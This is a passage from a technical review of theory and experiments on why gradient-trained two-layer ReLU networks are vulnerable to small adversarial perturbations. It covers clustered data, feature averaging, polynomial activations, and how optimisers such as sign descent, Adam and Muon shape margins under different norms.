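wⱼ = vⱼ Σ λᵢyᵢsᵢⱼxᵢ and bⱼ = vⱼ Σ λᵢyᵢsᵢⱼ.

Here sᵢⱼ is 1 if neuron j is active on example i, 0 if it is inactive, and a value between 0 and 1 if its weighted sum is exactly zero. As before, λᵢ is zero if the output margin of example i exceeds 1. The second equation rules out the robust network of the opening example. Neuron j in that network has weights wⱼ = 0.0002xⱼ, so its bias would have to be 0.0002, but it is −1.

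1. **Every example has an output margin of exactly 1.** Suppose one example had more. Its λ would be zero, so no neuron's weights would contain it, and the output on it would come only from the small inner products with other examples, at most p + 1 each (the 1 is for the bias). These can add up to more than 1 only if the weights contain some other example with a total coefficient above 3/(d + 1). But that example's inner product with itself, plus 1, is d + 1. A coefficient so large would push its own output margin above 1, and then its λ would have to be zero too, which is a contradiction.

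2. **Subtracting z from a positive example does not help the positive neurons.** A neuron with positive vⱼ contains positive examples with a plus sign and negative ones with a minus sign, exactly as Σ yᵢxᵢ does. Each example in the neuron contributes at least d − mp, in proportion to its coefficient, to the inner product of wⱼ with Σ yᵢxᵢ. The bound on m makes d − mp positive, so the weighted sums of these neurons can only fall or stay the same.

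3. **The negative neurons lower the output by at least 2.** By the same reasoning their weighted sums rise. Some of them may be inactive at first, in which case a rise has no immediate effect. But a neuron that is inactive on an example does not contain that example, so its weighted sum comes from small inner products and cannot be far below zero. The first part of the move, with η₁ = (p + 1)/(d − mp), brings all these neurons to the threshold. The second part uses the fact that together the negative neurons must be strong enough to give every negative example an output of −1. A further η₂ of order 1/(cm) is then enough to take the output from 1 to −1 or below.

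z is the sum of m nearly orthogonal vectors of length √d, multiplied by 1/(cm). The sum has length about √(md), so z has length about √(d/(c²m)). More examples make the network easier to fool in this regime, because each example adds to the effect of z on the neurons, while the length of the sum grows only as √m.

### Why the perturbation is universal and transfers

Apart from its sign, the direction of z is the same for every training example because it comes from Σ yᵢxᵢ, so z is a universal perturbation for the training set. When the classes are the same size, Σ yᵢxᵢ points from the average negative example to the average positive one. In the case with 2,500 inputs, a positive and a negative example are 141 apart, but the two class averages are 4 apart, and the input margin is half that distance.

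The direction also does not depend on the network's width, its starting weights or the KKT point that training reaches. Two networks trained on the same examples therefore share it, and an attacker who knows the training set can compute it without access to either network. The universal perturbation of Melamed and colleagues, by contrast, consists of one network's leftover random weights, so it changes with the starting weights. The shared direction also gives a reason, which the dimpled manifold model lacked, why moving inputs in the same direction can take them across the boundaries of different networks.

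This explanation is partial because the theorem only compares networks trained on the same data, whereas Szegedy and colleagues found that perturbations transfer even to a network trained on different data. The theorem would extend to a second training set if the difference between the class averages were similar there, which is plausible for photographs but false for random labels. *Theoretical Understanding of Learning from Adversarial Perturbations* provides related evidence by analysing a network with one hidden layer and mutually orthogonal training examples. In that setting, even perturbations of a few pixels contain enough information about the classes for another network to learn from them and generalise.

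### Experiments beyond the theorem's conditions

Vardi and colleagues tested whether the bound on the number of examples matters. They drew inputs at random from the sphere of radius √d, for d from 100 to 1,000, and assigned labels at random, so the networks could only memorize the training set. The number of examples was d to the power 0.5, 0.8, 1, 1.2 or 1.5, or about 32 to 31,600 for d = 1,000. Even the smallest set exceeds the theorem's exact limit, which is about three examples for random inputs in 1,000 dimensions.

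Training reaches a KKT point only in the limit, so they increased the step size to get close sooner. It started at 10⁻⁵ and grew by 10% every 100 steps until the exponential loss fell below 10⁻³⁰. At a fixed step size, reaching that loss would take more than 10³⁰ steps. They repeated each run with five random seeds. They counted an example as on the margin if its output margin was within 10% of the smallest.

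With √d examples, all of them were on the margin, as the first step of the proof implies, and with more examples, at least 92% were. In networks with 1,000 neurons, a single perturbation along Σ yᵢxᵢ, summed over the examples on the margin, flipped the classification of all those examples at a length far below √d, for every training set size tested. With as many examples as dimensions, varying the width from 100 to 8,000 neurons hardly changed the required length.

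These results support the conjecture of Vardi and colleagues that the limit on m is an artefact of the proof. They also show why Corollary 4.1 loosens the theorem's restrictions only slightly on random data, where nearly every example is on the margin. The corollary allows a training set of any size, with clusters and inputs of different lengths, provided that the examples on the margin satisfy the theorem's conditions. The other examples have λ = 0 and drop out of the equations.

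### Finite training, deeper networks and another activation

The theorem also covers only two-layer networks and perturbations of training examples, though *The Double-Edged Sword of Implicit Bias* (2023) extends it to clustered data and new test inputs. It describes the limit of training, and gradient descent can approach a KKT point slowly, as it does in the two-neuron network of Smorodinsky and colleagues.

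Exact convergence does not seem to be necessary for fragility. In *Feature Averaging*, Li, Pan and colleagues (2024) analyse gradient descent with finite steps on data scattered around k orthogonal centres of length √d. They prove that perturbations of order √(d/k) make the network misclassify after a number of steps of order 1/η, long before any KKT argument applies. This is the same formula as before, with centres in place of examples. The proof requires a very small random start and a dimension of at least order k¹⁰, which for ten centres is ten billion if the unspecified constant is 1. Theorem 4.1 holds at every KKT point, so Schechtman and Schreuder's convergence result for stochastic training extends it beyond gradient flow, though again only late in training.

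Two other analyses of orthogonal data suggest that the reasons training doesn't reach the robust network don't depend on the exact limit. *Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent for Two-layer ReLU and Leaky ReLU Networks* (2023) proves that ordinary gradient descent on nearly orthogonal examples also equalises their output margins in the long run. It measures the stable rank of the first-layer weights, which is roughly the number of directions in which the neurons point. For ReLU neurons with the same output sign, this number approaches about 2, compared with 5,000 in the robust network for 10,000 examples.

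*Mildly Overparameterized ReLU Networks on Orthogonal Data* (Town, Lewis and colleagues, 2026) follows the whole path of gradient flow from very small starting weights, with a squared-error loss and no biases. The loss stays flat for long periods and then drops suddenly. At each drop, one more neuron grows from almost nothing and fits all the remaining examples that activate it and have a label of the right sign. In one run, six neurons fit 64 examples. The squared length of the final weights grows only as √n for n examples, which is within a constant factor of the smallest possible. With one neuron per example, it would grow as n. The theorem is about the size of the weights, not robustness, but it makes it very unlikely that changing the loss would lead training to the robust solution by a different route.

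For deeper networks, the theory mostly concerns random weights. *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026) studies deep convolutional networks with random weights, and its proof bounds how much the gradient can change near an input. In *Gradient Flow Provably Learns Robust Classifiers for Orthonormal GMMs*, Min and Vidal (2025) report an experiment with networks trained on 20 orthogonal clusters in 2,000 dimensions. A two-layer ReLU network, a four-layer ReLU network and a network with the smooth tanh function in place of the ReLU were all not robust.

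The same paper contains the most serious qualification of the result. Min and Vidal replace the output of each neuron by

max(0, wⱼ·x)^p / ‖wⱼ‖^(p−1),

which for an input of length 1 equals the usual ReLU output times the (p − 1)th power of the cosine of the angle between the input and the neuron's weights. A neuron at nearly a right angle to the input then contributes almost nothing. In the opening example, scaled so that the inputs have length 1, the harmful perturbation adds 0.0004 to each of 5,000 coordinates. With p = 1 the negative neurons respond with 5,000 × 0.0004 = 2, but with p = 3 they respond with 5,000 × 0.0004³, or about 0.0000003. The activation provides the buffer that previously required large negative biases, without lengthening the weights.

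Min and Vidal prove that for p above 2, gradient flow from small initial weights finds a network that withstands perturbations of length almost √2/2 when the clusters are tight. That is half the distance between two cluster centres and the most any accurate classifier can achieve on these data. The theorem assumes squared-error loss, balanced initial weights and clusters of equal size, so it doesn't directly contradict Theorem 4.1. But it does mean that gradient descent alone doesn't cause the fragility, since with a different activation the same training method can find a robust network without adversarial examples in the training data.

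## Clustered data: accurate networks that average their features

The theorem of Vardi and colleagues covers only perturbations of training examples and requires fewer examples than dimensions. Frei, Vardi, Bartlett and Srebro remove both limits in *The Double-Edged Sword of Implicit Bias*. They assume that the data form clusters whose centres, rather than the examples themselves, are nearly orthogonal. Gradient flow then leads to a network that labels almost all new inputs correctly, although a small perturbation flips its prediction on almost all of them.

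### Accuracy and fragility on new inputs

Each input comes from one of k equally likely clusters. Cluster j has a fixed label yⱼ, +1 or −1, and a centre μⱼ of length √d, where d is the number of input dimensions. An input is its cluster's centre plus normally distributed noise with standard deviation σ ≤ 1 in each coordinate. If σ = 1/√d, for example, an input is at a distance of about 1 from its centre, while two centres are about √(2d) apart. Gradient flow trains both layers of a two-layer ReLU network of any width on inputs and their labels, with no information about the clusters.

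Theorem 3.1 applies to every KKT point of the parameter-space margin problem, and so to the limit of gradient flow once the average loss on the n training examples has fallen below 1/n. If n is at least k(ln d)², such a network misclassifies only a tiny share of new inputs, with high probability over the training set. No method could achieve this with fewer examples, apart from the logarithmic factor, because the training set must contain at least one example from every cluster. The result doesn't depend on the network's width, so even a network with far more weights than examples does not overfit harmfully.

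The theorem also requires an upper limit on n. Among exponentially many examples, a few would fall close to the centre of a cluster with the other label, and a network that fitted them would be fitting noise. The limit is mild, since with d = 10,000, σ = 1/√d and 26 clusters, the theorem covers training sets of about 2,200 to 54 million examples and guarantees, with 99% probability, an error rate below one in a billion.

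As with nearly orthogonal examples, a robust network exists for the same data (Theorem 4.1). It has one neuron per cluster, each with weights 4μⱼ/d and a bias of −2, and it withstands perturbations of length √d/8. No accurate classifier can withstand perturbations of a larger order than √d, because the distance between clusters is also of order √d.

Training does not find this network. Theorem 4.2 puts the centres in place of the examples in the earlier perturbation:

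z = η Σ yⱼμⱼ, with η > 0 and length at most of order √(d/(c²k)),

where c is the smaller class's share of the clusters. For every KKT point, subtracting z from a positive input or adding it to a negative one flips the prediction on almost all new inputs. When σ tends to zero, every example sits exactly on a centre and the result reduces to that of Vardi and colleagues.

The length of z depends on the number of clusters, not the number of examples, so collecting more data from the same clusters does not help. Its direction depends only on the centres and their labels, so two networks trained on separate samples share the same universal perturbation, which the earlier theorem could not show.

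Frei and colleagues also compare the trained network with the nearest-neighbour rule, which copies the label of the closest training example. When σ = 1/√d, this rule is as accurate as the network, but flipping the rule's prediction takes a perturbation of order √d. The training set therefore contains enough information for robust classification, and the network is fragile because of how it is trained on that data.

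### Sensitivity to every cluster at once

A linear classifier shows where the factor of √k comes from. Suppose there are k = 100 orthogonal cluster centres μⱼ, each of length 100, in d = 10,000 dimensions, and let the weight vector be w = (1/d) Σ yⱼμⱼ. At the centre of a positive cluster the output is 1, and only that cluster's term in w contributes to it. But all 100 terms, each of length 0.01, contribute to the length of w, which is √100 × 0.01 = 0.1. The input margin is therefore 1/0.1 = 10, even though the nearest centre with the other label is 141 away.

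Only one neuron of the robust network is active near any input, so the network responds to only one of these directions there. The network's output is 2 and its gradient has length 4/√d = 0.04, so the boundary is 50 away. Frei and colleagues use the KKT conditions to show that trained ReLU networks, though not linear, are sensitive to all k cluster directions, as the linear classifier is. The linear classifier labels almost all new inputs correctly, so high accuracy does not require a more robust classifier.

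### Class averages or single clusters

These theorems bound what a perturbation can do to the trained network but don't describe its neurons. Min and Vidal (2024), in *Can Implicit Bias Imply Adversarial Robustness?*, proposed a description. They use exactly orthogonal centres, leave out the biases and divide all lengths by √d, so that every centre has length 1. They then compare two classifiers:

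A(x) = max(0, Σ₊ μⱼ·x) − max(0, Σ₋ μⱼ·x),

C(x) = Σ₊ max(0, μⱼ·x)^p − Σ₋ max(0, μⱼ·x)^p.

Σ₊ sums over the positive clusters and Σ₋ over the negative ones. A has one neuron per class, which points towards that class's average. C has one neuron per cluster and raises each neuron's output to the power p.

Suppose there are 100 clusters, 50 with each label, and the input is the centre of a positive cluster. The perturbation subtracts 0.01 along each positive centre and adds 0.01 along each negative one.

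- In A, the positive neuron falls from 1 to 1 − 50 × 0.01 = 0.5, and the negative neuron rises from 0 to 0.5, so the output is zero. The perturbation has length √100 × 0.01 = 0.1.
- In C with p = 2, the input's own neuron still gives 0.99² = 0.98, and the 50 negative neurons together give 50 × 0.01² = 0.005. The output has hardly changed.

For A, the critical length is 1/√k in general, and Min and Vidal prove that shorter perturbations almost always fail when the noise is small. For C with p ≥ 2, the shortest successful perturbation moves the input to the midpoint between its own cluster centre and a centre with the other label. This perturbation has length √2/2 (about 0.71), regardless of the number of clusters.

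The power p matters as much as the directions of the neurons. With p = 1, C has an ordinary ReLU neuron for each cluster, but all 50 negative neurons respond in full to a small perturbation. A perturbation of length 1/√51 = 0.14 is then enough to change the classification, which is hardly better than 0.1. A robust classifier has to tell the clusters apart and suppress the weak responses of the other clusters' neurons. The network in Theorem 4.1 does this with negative biases.

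Min and Vidal derive the upper limit of 0.71 by showing that an attacker with that radius can move inputs from two opposite clusters to the same place near the midpoint of their centres. Any label the classifier gives there is wrong for one of the two clusters, so at least half of all inputs are vulnerable if the classes have equally many clusters. The most accurate possible classifier essentially picks the nearest centre. In high dimensions it withstands almost any perturbation shorter than 0.71, so there is no trade-off between accuracy and robustness in this setting.

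### How neurons come to point at averages

When the starting weights are very small, training has two phases. In the first, the network's outputs are close to zero, so all examples have nearly equal influence on the gradient, and the neurons' weight vectors change direction but stay small. In the second, the weights grow and the network fits the data.

Min and Vidal derive an approximate equation for the turning phase. Take a neuron with a positive output weight, and let c₁ and c₂ be the cosines of its angles to two positive centres on which it is active. Each centre pulls the neuron's direction towards itself with strength pcⱼ^(p−1). It follows that the logarithm of c₁/c₂ changes at the rate

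p(c₁^(p−2) − c₂^(p−2)).

Suppose c₁ is the larger cosine. For an ordinary ReLU, p = 1 and the rate is 1/c₁ − 1/c₂, which is negative, so the two cosines even out and the neuron turns towards an average of the centres. For p = 2 the ratio stays constant. For p = 3 the rate is 3(c₁ − c₂), so the larger cosine grows relative to the smaller one and the neuron ends up pointing at a single centre.

In 2024, Min and Vidal proved only part of this. For a training set of the exact centres, they showed that ReLU neurons close to their class average stay close throughout the turning phase. When p is at least 3, neurons that are not already close to the average never get close. They conjectured that the fully trained network approximates A when p = 1 and C when p is at least 3.

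Their simulations supported the conjecture. They trained networks of 2,000 neurons on ten noisy clusters in 1,000 dimensions. With p = 1, all the neurons that contributed much to the output pointed at one of the two class averages. With p = 3, each of these neurons pointed at a single cluster centre, and together they covered all ten.

Li and colleagues proved the ReLU half of the conjecture in *Feature Averaging*, for a slightly different setting with fixed output weights. In their finite-step analysis, described above, every positive neuron's weights end up close to λ Σ₊ μⱼ/d and every negative neuron's weights close to λ Σ₋ μⱼ/d, with the same λ for all neurons and negligible biases. They call this feature averaging because each centre is a feature the network could have used on its own.

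### Labels for every cluster

Training with two labels merges the clusters, but Li and colleagues prove that labelling each cluster separately keeps them apart (Theorem 4.7). They train a network with one output score per cluster to predict which cluster an example came from. The softmax function turns these scores into probabilities by exponentiating them and dividing each result by the total. To recover the two-class prediction, they add up the probabilities of the positive clusters and subtract those of the negative ones. With this training, each neuron's weights align with a single cluster centre, and the classifier withstands perturbations of order √d.

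The softmax takes the place of the negative biases. Suppose an input's own cluster scores 20 and the other 99 score 0. The perturbation that made A misclassify lowers the first score to 19.8 and raises the scores of the 50 negative clusters to 0.2. After exponentiation, the input's own cluster contributes about 400 million and the 50 negative clusters contribute about 61 in total.

Finer labels alone do not guarantee robustness. Li and colleagues construct a network that identifies every cluster correctly with almost no loss, yet is fragile (Proposition 4.8). Its neuron for cluster j has weights μⱼ + Σ μₗ, where the sum runs over all clusters with the same label as j. With 100 clusters and centres of length 1, a perturbation of about 0.2 flips its two-class prediction. Gradient descent avoids this solution when trained with k labels, so the implicit bias that harms robustness with two labels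 improves it here.

The proof for k labels requires on the order of k⁸/η steps, compared with 1/η for the averaging result. Both results require a dimension of at least order k¹⁰. The experiments use more ordinary sizes. Li and colleagues merged the ten CIFAR-10 classes into two groups of five and trained a small ReLU network on features from a pretrained ResNet18, a deep image network. With two labels, each neuron aligned about equally with all five classes in its group, whereas with ten labels it aligned mainly with one class.

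They also trained ResNet18 from scratch on this task and on telling even from odd MNIST digits. On both tasks, training with ten labels gave higher accuracy under PGD attack than training with two. To get a two-class prediction from the ten-label network, they added and subtracted the raw scores instead of the softmax probabilities, which may have understated the benefit. For ten ideal clusters, using raw scores gives a margin of 0.41, compared with 0.71 for softmax probabilities and 0.32 for class averages.

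The remedy needs someone to identify the clusters, and ordinary class labels are probably too coarse for this. GoogLeNet was trained to distinguish 1,000 classes and is still easy to fool. A class such as "dog" may contain many clusters whose features training averages. Li and colleagues cite earlier studies in which labelling the parts of objects made recognition systems more robust, which fits this explanation.

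### A polynomial ReLU

The other remedy keeps the two labels and changes the neurons' activation function. Min and Vidal's activation, introduced above, weakens a neuron's response to inputs that are not aligned with its weights. If the input and the weights both have length 1 and are 60° apart, the neuron outputs 0.5 with p = 1 and 0.125 with p = 3. A neuron that points toward a class average is poorly aligned with each cluster centre, so it needs much larger weights to produce the same output.

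This changes which network has the larger parameter-space margin. For 100 clusters, 50 with each label, a short calculation gives the squared length of the shortest weight vector that has an output margin of 1 on every centre.

| Power p | Squared length, class averages | Input margin, class averages | Squared length, single clusters | Input margin, single clusters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 28 | 0.10 | 200 | 0.14 |
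| 2 | 200 | 0.10 | 200 | 0.71 |
| 3 | 1,414 | 0.10 | 200 | 0.71 |

With an ordinary ReLU, pointing the neurons at class averages gives a much shorter weight vector than pointing each one at a single cluster. The two arrangements tie at p = 2, and above that the single-cluster network has the shorter weight vector. A preference for short weight vectors therefore favours the fragile network with an ordinary ReLU and the robust network when p > 2. The turning phase has the same threshold of p = 2.

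Min and Vidal proved the polynomial half of their conjecture in 2025, for every p above 2. During the turning phase, each neuron's direction approaches the centre that was closest in angle at the start. The neurons assigned to each cluster then grow until their squared lengths add up to about 1. The trained network therefore approximates C with an error of order α², up to logarithmic factors, where α is the typical distance of an input from its centre.

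The proof requires starting weights that random initialisation doesn't provide. Each cluster needs at least one neuron that starts clearly closer to that cluster's centre than to any other centre, but in high dimensions random neurons are almost perpendicular to all the centres. The starting weights must also be of order α^(8k), ignoring logarithmic factors, or 10⁻⁸⁰ for ten clusters and α = 0.1. In experiments, however, gradient descent reached the same classifier from random starting weights scaled by 10⁻⁷, although the neurons took longer to align.

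It remains open what happens with the logistic loss or in the limit of infinite training time. The proof uses the squared-error loss, because the growth phase is easier to analyse that way, and covers training only up to a finite time.

In other experiments, small changes to the method removed the benefit. Min and Vidal trained networks on 20 clusters in 2,000 dimensions until the networks classified every training example correctly. The polynomial network was not robust when the starting weights were larger, with a variance of 0.25. Min and Vidal attribute this to the off-subspace weights that Melamed and colleagues studied, because tight clusters lie close to a low-dimensional subspace.

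Training without the division by ‖wⱼ‖^(p−1) also failed to find a robust classifier. The division changes the path of gradient descent but not which functions the network can represent, since the output weights can absorb it. Two networks can therefore both be able to represent a robust classifier, while training finds it in only one of them.

### Results on real data

Min and Vidal's 2024 paper also tests the activation on real images, with starting weights of the usual size. The table shows the accuracy of two-layer networks trained to recognise the ten MNIST digits, averaged over five runs.

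| Attack | p = 1 | p = 2 | p = 3 | p = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 98.1% | 98.2% | 98.2% | 98.0% |
| Perturbation of length 1 | 30.1% | 64.0% | 72.6% | 77.5% |
| Perturbation of length 2 | 0.7% | 10.1% | 16.5% | 23.9% |
| Each pixel changed by up to 0.1 | 4.0% | 34.6% | 52.2% | 63.7% |

The gain is large, and accuracy on unperturbed images is almost unchanged, but the theory of single-cluster neurons only partly explains it. More than half of the improvement against perturbations of length 1 comes from raising p from 1 to 2, although single clusters have no advantage over averages at p = 2 in the calculations above. In a related test of telling even digits from odd ones, Min and Vidal found that the neurons had not learned individual digits. They also found that the hidden layer's outputs varied in more directions for larger p, and conjecture that this accounts for the robustness.

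Gradient-based attacks may also overstate the gain. Exactly at a cluster centre, the other clusters contribute nothing to the gradient of C with p above 1, because their neurons have zero slope there. An attack that follows this gradient moves straight towards the origin and needs a perturbation of length 1 to bring the output to zero, although one of length 0.71 would be enough. Noise in the inputs and random starting points for the attack reduce this problem, but the accuracies in the table are still upper limits.

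In another experiment, Min and Vidal used a pretrained ResNet152 to extract features from Caltech256, a collection of object photographs, and grouped its categories into ten arbitrary superclasses. Larger values of p again gave higher accuracy and more robustness. The method suits pretrained features because they tend to form clusters. Emmanouilidis, Ding and colleagues (2026) use similar structure to seek guaranteed robustness in *Certified Robustness from Approximate Gaussian Mixture Structures in Pretrained Latent Spaces*. But a new classifier on top of fixed features cannot prevent a small change in the pixels from causing a large change in the features.

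### What near-orthogonality excludes

Frei and colleagues assume that

k (largest |μᵢ·μⱼ| + 4σ√d ln d + 1) ≤ (d − 4σ√d ln d + 1)/10.

The cosine between any two centres can therefore be at most about 1/(10k), which is 0.01 for ten clusters. Even without noise, there can be at most about d/10 clusters, and noise lowers this limit sharply. With σ = 1/√d, the assumption allows 9 clusters in the 3,072 dimensions of CIFAR-10 and 309 in the 150,528 dimensions of a larger photograph. For the larger photographs, each input lies about 1 away from its cluster's centre, which has length 388, so each cluster consists of nearly identical images. With σ = 1, even two clusters need about 1.4 million dimensions.

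Raw images are far from orthogonal, because pixel values are never negative and most images share a good deal of brightness. Min and Vidal therefore subtract the mean image. After that, MNIST images of the same digit are strongly correlated, while images of different digits tend to have small or negative correlations, which matches the assumption only loosely.

The assumption also rules out classes whose clusters resemble one another, and averaging does less harm there. Suppose that the 50 centres in each class have a cosine of r with one another and are still orthogonal to those of the other class. If the neurons still point at the class averages, the input margin at a centre is

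√((1 + 49r)/100).

This gives 0.10 for r = 0, 0.24 for r = 0.1 and 0.50 for r = 0.5, while the best possible margin stays at 0.71. Averaging greatly reduces the margin when a class combines many unrelated kinds of input, as in the arbitrary groupings of CIFAR-10 and Caltech256 classes, and reduces it much less when the members of a class look alike.

Similar clusters with opposite labels limit the margin of any classifier. If the centres of two such clusters have length 1 and a cosine similarity of 0.9, they are only 0.45 apart, and no classifier can give both a margin above 0.22. Frei and colleagues keep the clusters far apart because training can be responsible for a small margin only if the data allow a larger one.

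## One strong feature and many weak ones: the optimiser and the measure of distance

All the margins so far have been Euclidean distances. Attacks on images often limit the change to each pixel instead of the total length of the change. The boundary with the widest Euclidean margin can have a tiny margin against such attacks when the classifier spreads its weight over thousands of weakly informative inputs. Other optimisers lead to boundaries with the widest margin under other measures of distance.

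### Three measures of distance

Three norms are in common use for the size of a perturbation r:

- the ℓ1 norm ‖r‖₁, the sum of the absolute changes to the coordinates;
- the ℓ2 norm ‖r‖₂, the Euclidean length;
- the ℓ∞ norm ‖r‖∞, the largest absolute change to any coordinate.

The ℓ1, ℓ2 and ℓ∞ norms can rank perturbations differently. A change of 1 to a single pixel has size 1 in all three norms. A change of 0.02 to each of 10,000 pixels has an ℓ∞ norm of 0.02, an ℓ2 norm of 2 and an ℓ1 norm of 200.

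For a linear classifier, the distance to the boundary depends on how much a perturbation of size ε can change the output w·x + b. Under an ℓ∞ limit, the best attack changes every coordinate by ε, each in the more harmful direction, so the output changes by ε‖w‖₁. Under an ℓ1 limit, the best attack changes only the coordinate with the largest absolute weight, and the output changes by ε‖w‖∞. Under an ℓ2 limit, the best attack moves x along w, and the output changes by ε‖w‖₂.

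The norm of w in each result is the dual of the norm that limits the perturbation. The dual norm of w is the largest value that w·r can take when r has norm 1. The dual of the ℓp norm is the ℓq norm with 1/p + 1/q = 1, so

ℓp margin = |w·x + b| / ‖w‖_q.

In the earlier example with w = (3, 4), x = (3, −1) and an ℓ2 margin of 1, the ℓ1 margin is 5/4 and the ℓ∞ margin is 5/7. Yan, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *When Muon Optimizer Meets Adversarial Training*, use the same formula to estimate the margins of networks, with the gradient in place of w. Curvature can make the estimate wrong, as in the Euclidean case.

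### Ten thousand weak coordinates

Suppose there are two training examples, x with label +1 and −x with label −1. The first coordinate of x is 1 and the other 10,000 are 0.01. Any single coordinate can separate the examples, but the first separates them by a much wider gap.

The strong coordinate contributes 1 to the squared length of x, and the weak ones together contribute 10,000 × 0.0001 = 1. The gradient of the loss is always a multiple of x, so gradient descent from zero weights produces a w proportional to x. With w = x, the output on x is 2 and the ℓ2 margin is 2/√2 = √2. No classifier can have a larger ℓ2 margin, because this boundary lies halfway between the two examples.

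The ℓ∞ margin is 2/‖w‖₁ = 2/101, or about 0.02. If an attacker subtracts 0.02 from every coordinate of x, the strong coordinate falls only from 1 to 0.98, but every weak coordinate goes from 0.01 to −0.01. The output becomes 0.98 − 1 = −0.02, and the predicted label flips. A classifier that uses only the strong coordinate has an ℓ∞ margin of 1, about 50 times as large.

This attack is consistent with the wide Euclidean margin, since a change of 0.02 in each of 10,001 coordinates has length 2, which is more than √2. For images, though, a faint change spread over all the pixels may be harder to see than a shorter change concentrated in a few.

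The example is close to the worst case for 10,000 weak coordinates. With n weak coordinates of size s, the ℓ∞ margin after gradient descent is (1 + ns²)/(1 + ns). For n = 10,000 this is about 0.09 when s = 0.001 and 0.10 when s = 0.1, and it is smallest when s is near 0.01. More generally, ‖w‖₁ is at most √d times ‖w‖₂ in d dimensions, so the classifier with the widest Euclidean margin always has an ℓ∞ margin at least 1/√d times the best possible. This bound still allows the ℓ∞ margin to be 55 times smaller than the best possible for CIFAR-10 images, and 388 times smaller for a photograph with 150,528 input values.

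### Each optimiser has its own margin

Gradient descent is one of a family of methods called steepest descent. Each method measures the size of a step with a norm and takes the step that, to first order, lowers the loss most for its size.

- With the ℓ2 norm, this is gradient descent.
- With the ℓ∞ norm, it is sign descent, which changes every weight by the same amount and uses only the sign of each weight's gradient.
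- With the ℓ1 norm, it is coordinate descent, which changes only the weight with the largest gradient.

The table shows where each method leads in the example if it starts from zero weights.

| Method | Direction of w | ℓ1 margin | ℓ2 margin | ℓ∞ margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient descent | (1, 0.01, …, 0.01) | 2 | 1.41 | 0.020 |
| Sign descent | (1, 1, …, 1) | 101 | 1.01 | 0.010 |
| Coordinate descent | (1, 0, …, 0) | 1 | 1 | 1 |

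Each method gets the best possible margin in one column. Gunasekar, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *Characterizing Implicit Bias in Terms of Optimization Geometry*, proved that this holds for any linearly separable data. With the exponential loss and small enough steps, steepest descent in a given norm drives the smallest output margin, divided by that norm of w, to its largest possible value γ. The starting weights don't matter. For infinitely small steps, the argument is short:

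1. Some weight vector u of norm 1 gives every example an output margin of at least γ. Moving the weights along u raises every output margin at a rate of at least γ, so the loss L falls at a rate of at least γL.
2. Steepest descent lowers the loss at least this fast for the same distance travelled. So ln(1/L) rises by at least γ for each unit of distance.
3. The norm of w grows by at most the distance travelled, and the smallest output margin is at least ln(1/L). The smallest output margin is therefore at least γ‖w‖ minus a constant. As ‖w‖ grows without limit, the constant stops mattering.

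Faghri, Gowal and colleagues (2021), in *Bridging the Gap Between Adversarial Robustness and Optimization Bias*, combined this theorem with the dual-norm formula. They concluded that gradient descent finds the linear classifier most robust to ℓ2 changes, sign descent the one most robust to ℓ1 changes, and coordinate descent the one most robust to ℓ∞ changes. To test this, they measured the largest perturbation each classifier withstood on synthetic separable data with more dimensions than examples, using three random seeds. For each attack, the predicted optimiser gave the most robust classifier, and the gaps widened as the number of dimensions per example grew. A very weak explicit penalty on the matching norm of w worked as well as the right optimiser.

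The architecture can also change the measure of distance. Faghri and colleagues show that gradient descent on a two-layer linear convolutional network produces a classifier that is maximally robust to perturbations in which the size of each Fourier coefficient (the strength of each spatial frequency) is limited. The network computes a linear function of its input, like a plain linear classifier, but training it leads to a different boundary.

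Some optimisers don't fit this scheme. AdaGrad divides each weight's gradient by the square root of the sum of its squared past values. Gunasekar and colleagues show that these sums stay finite, so early gradients keep their influence and the final boundary can depend on the starting weights and the step size. They also note that coordinate descent can miss its maximum-margin boundary if it always takes the step length that lowers the loss most.

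### What the "ℓ∞ margin" of sign descent measures

Papers on sign descent and Adam, a widely used adaptive optimiser, often report that these methods maximise the "ℓ∞ margin". This is the smallest output margin divided by ‖w‖∞, the size of the largest weight. Despite the name, it is a distance in the ℓ1 norm, by the dual-norm formula. Keeping the largest weight small limits the damage from a large change to a few inputs, such as pixels, but not from small changes to all of them. In the example, sign descent has the largest margin of the three methods when measured in ℓ1 distance and the smallest in ℓ∞ distance.

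*Flavors of Margin* (Tsilivis, Gronich and colleagues, 2024) departs from the usual terminology for this reason and calls the quantity the ℓ1 margin. The term "largest-weight margin" avoids the ambiguity.

In a network with several layers, the largest-weight margin is an even weaker guide to the input margin. Take a two-layer ReLU network with m hidden neurons and no biases, and scale it so that its largest weight is 1. An ℓ1 change of size r in the input changes each neuron's weighted sum by at most r, so the output changes by at most mr. The ℓ1 input margin is therefore at least 1/m of the largest-weight margin. For ℓ∞ changes in d dimensions, the same argument guarantees only 1/(md) of the largest-weight margin.

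### Adam and Muon in deeper networks

Tsilivis and colleagues extended the theorem on steepest descent from linear classifiers to homogeneous networks, in the limit of infinitely small steps. Lyu and Li's conclusions for gradient flow carry over to every steepest descent method, with the optimiser's norm in place of the Euclidean length of the weights. The extended theorem does not guarantee that the direction of the weights converges.

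Adam can behave like sign descent, which is a steepest descent method, although Adam itself is not. For each weight, it divides a running average of the gradient by the square root of a running average of the squared gradient. If the gradient changes slowly, this ratio is close to the gradient's sign, +1 or −1. Muon, a newer optimiser, treats each layer's weights as a matrix and adjusts each update to have the same strength in all directions. The corresponding norm is the spectral norm, the largest factor by which a matrix can stretch an input.

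Gronich and Vardi proved that Adam converges to a KKT point of the margin-maximisation problem in which a network's size is measured by its largest weight. Muon converges to a KKT point of the version that uses the largest spectral norm of any layer. The proofs assume that the network is smooth, that step sizes shrink quickly during training, and that the direction of the weights converges. Gronich and Vardi tested the predictions by training two-layer networks to tell odd from even digits on 2,048 MNIST images. Over ten seeds, gradient descent reached the largest parameter-space margin under the Euclidean norm, Muon under the spectral norm, and Adam and sign descent with momentum under the largest-weight norm. The same pattern appeared with ordinary ReLUs, which the proofs don't cover.

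Muon's margin has a more direct link to Euclidean robustness than Adam's. Like the Euclidean parameter-space margin, the spectral margin is a lower bound on the input margin, and for any given network it is at least as tight. Gronich and Vardi leave open the effect on adversarial robustness.

*Watch Your Step* (Gronich and Vardi, 2026) shows that whether Adam resembles sign descent depends on how its step size changes during training. Adam keeps a running average of squared gradients for each weight, and this average can fall to no less than β₂ (usually 0.999) times its previous value at each step. Late in training, the squared gradients can shrink about as fast as this limit or faster. The averages then consist mostly of old squared gradients, and the ratios between different weights' averages stop changing. Adam then acts like gradient descent with a separate, fixed step size for each weight.

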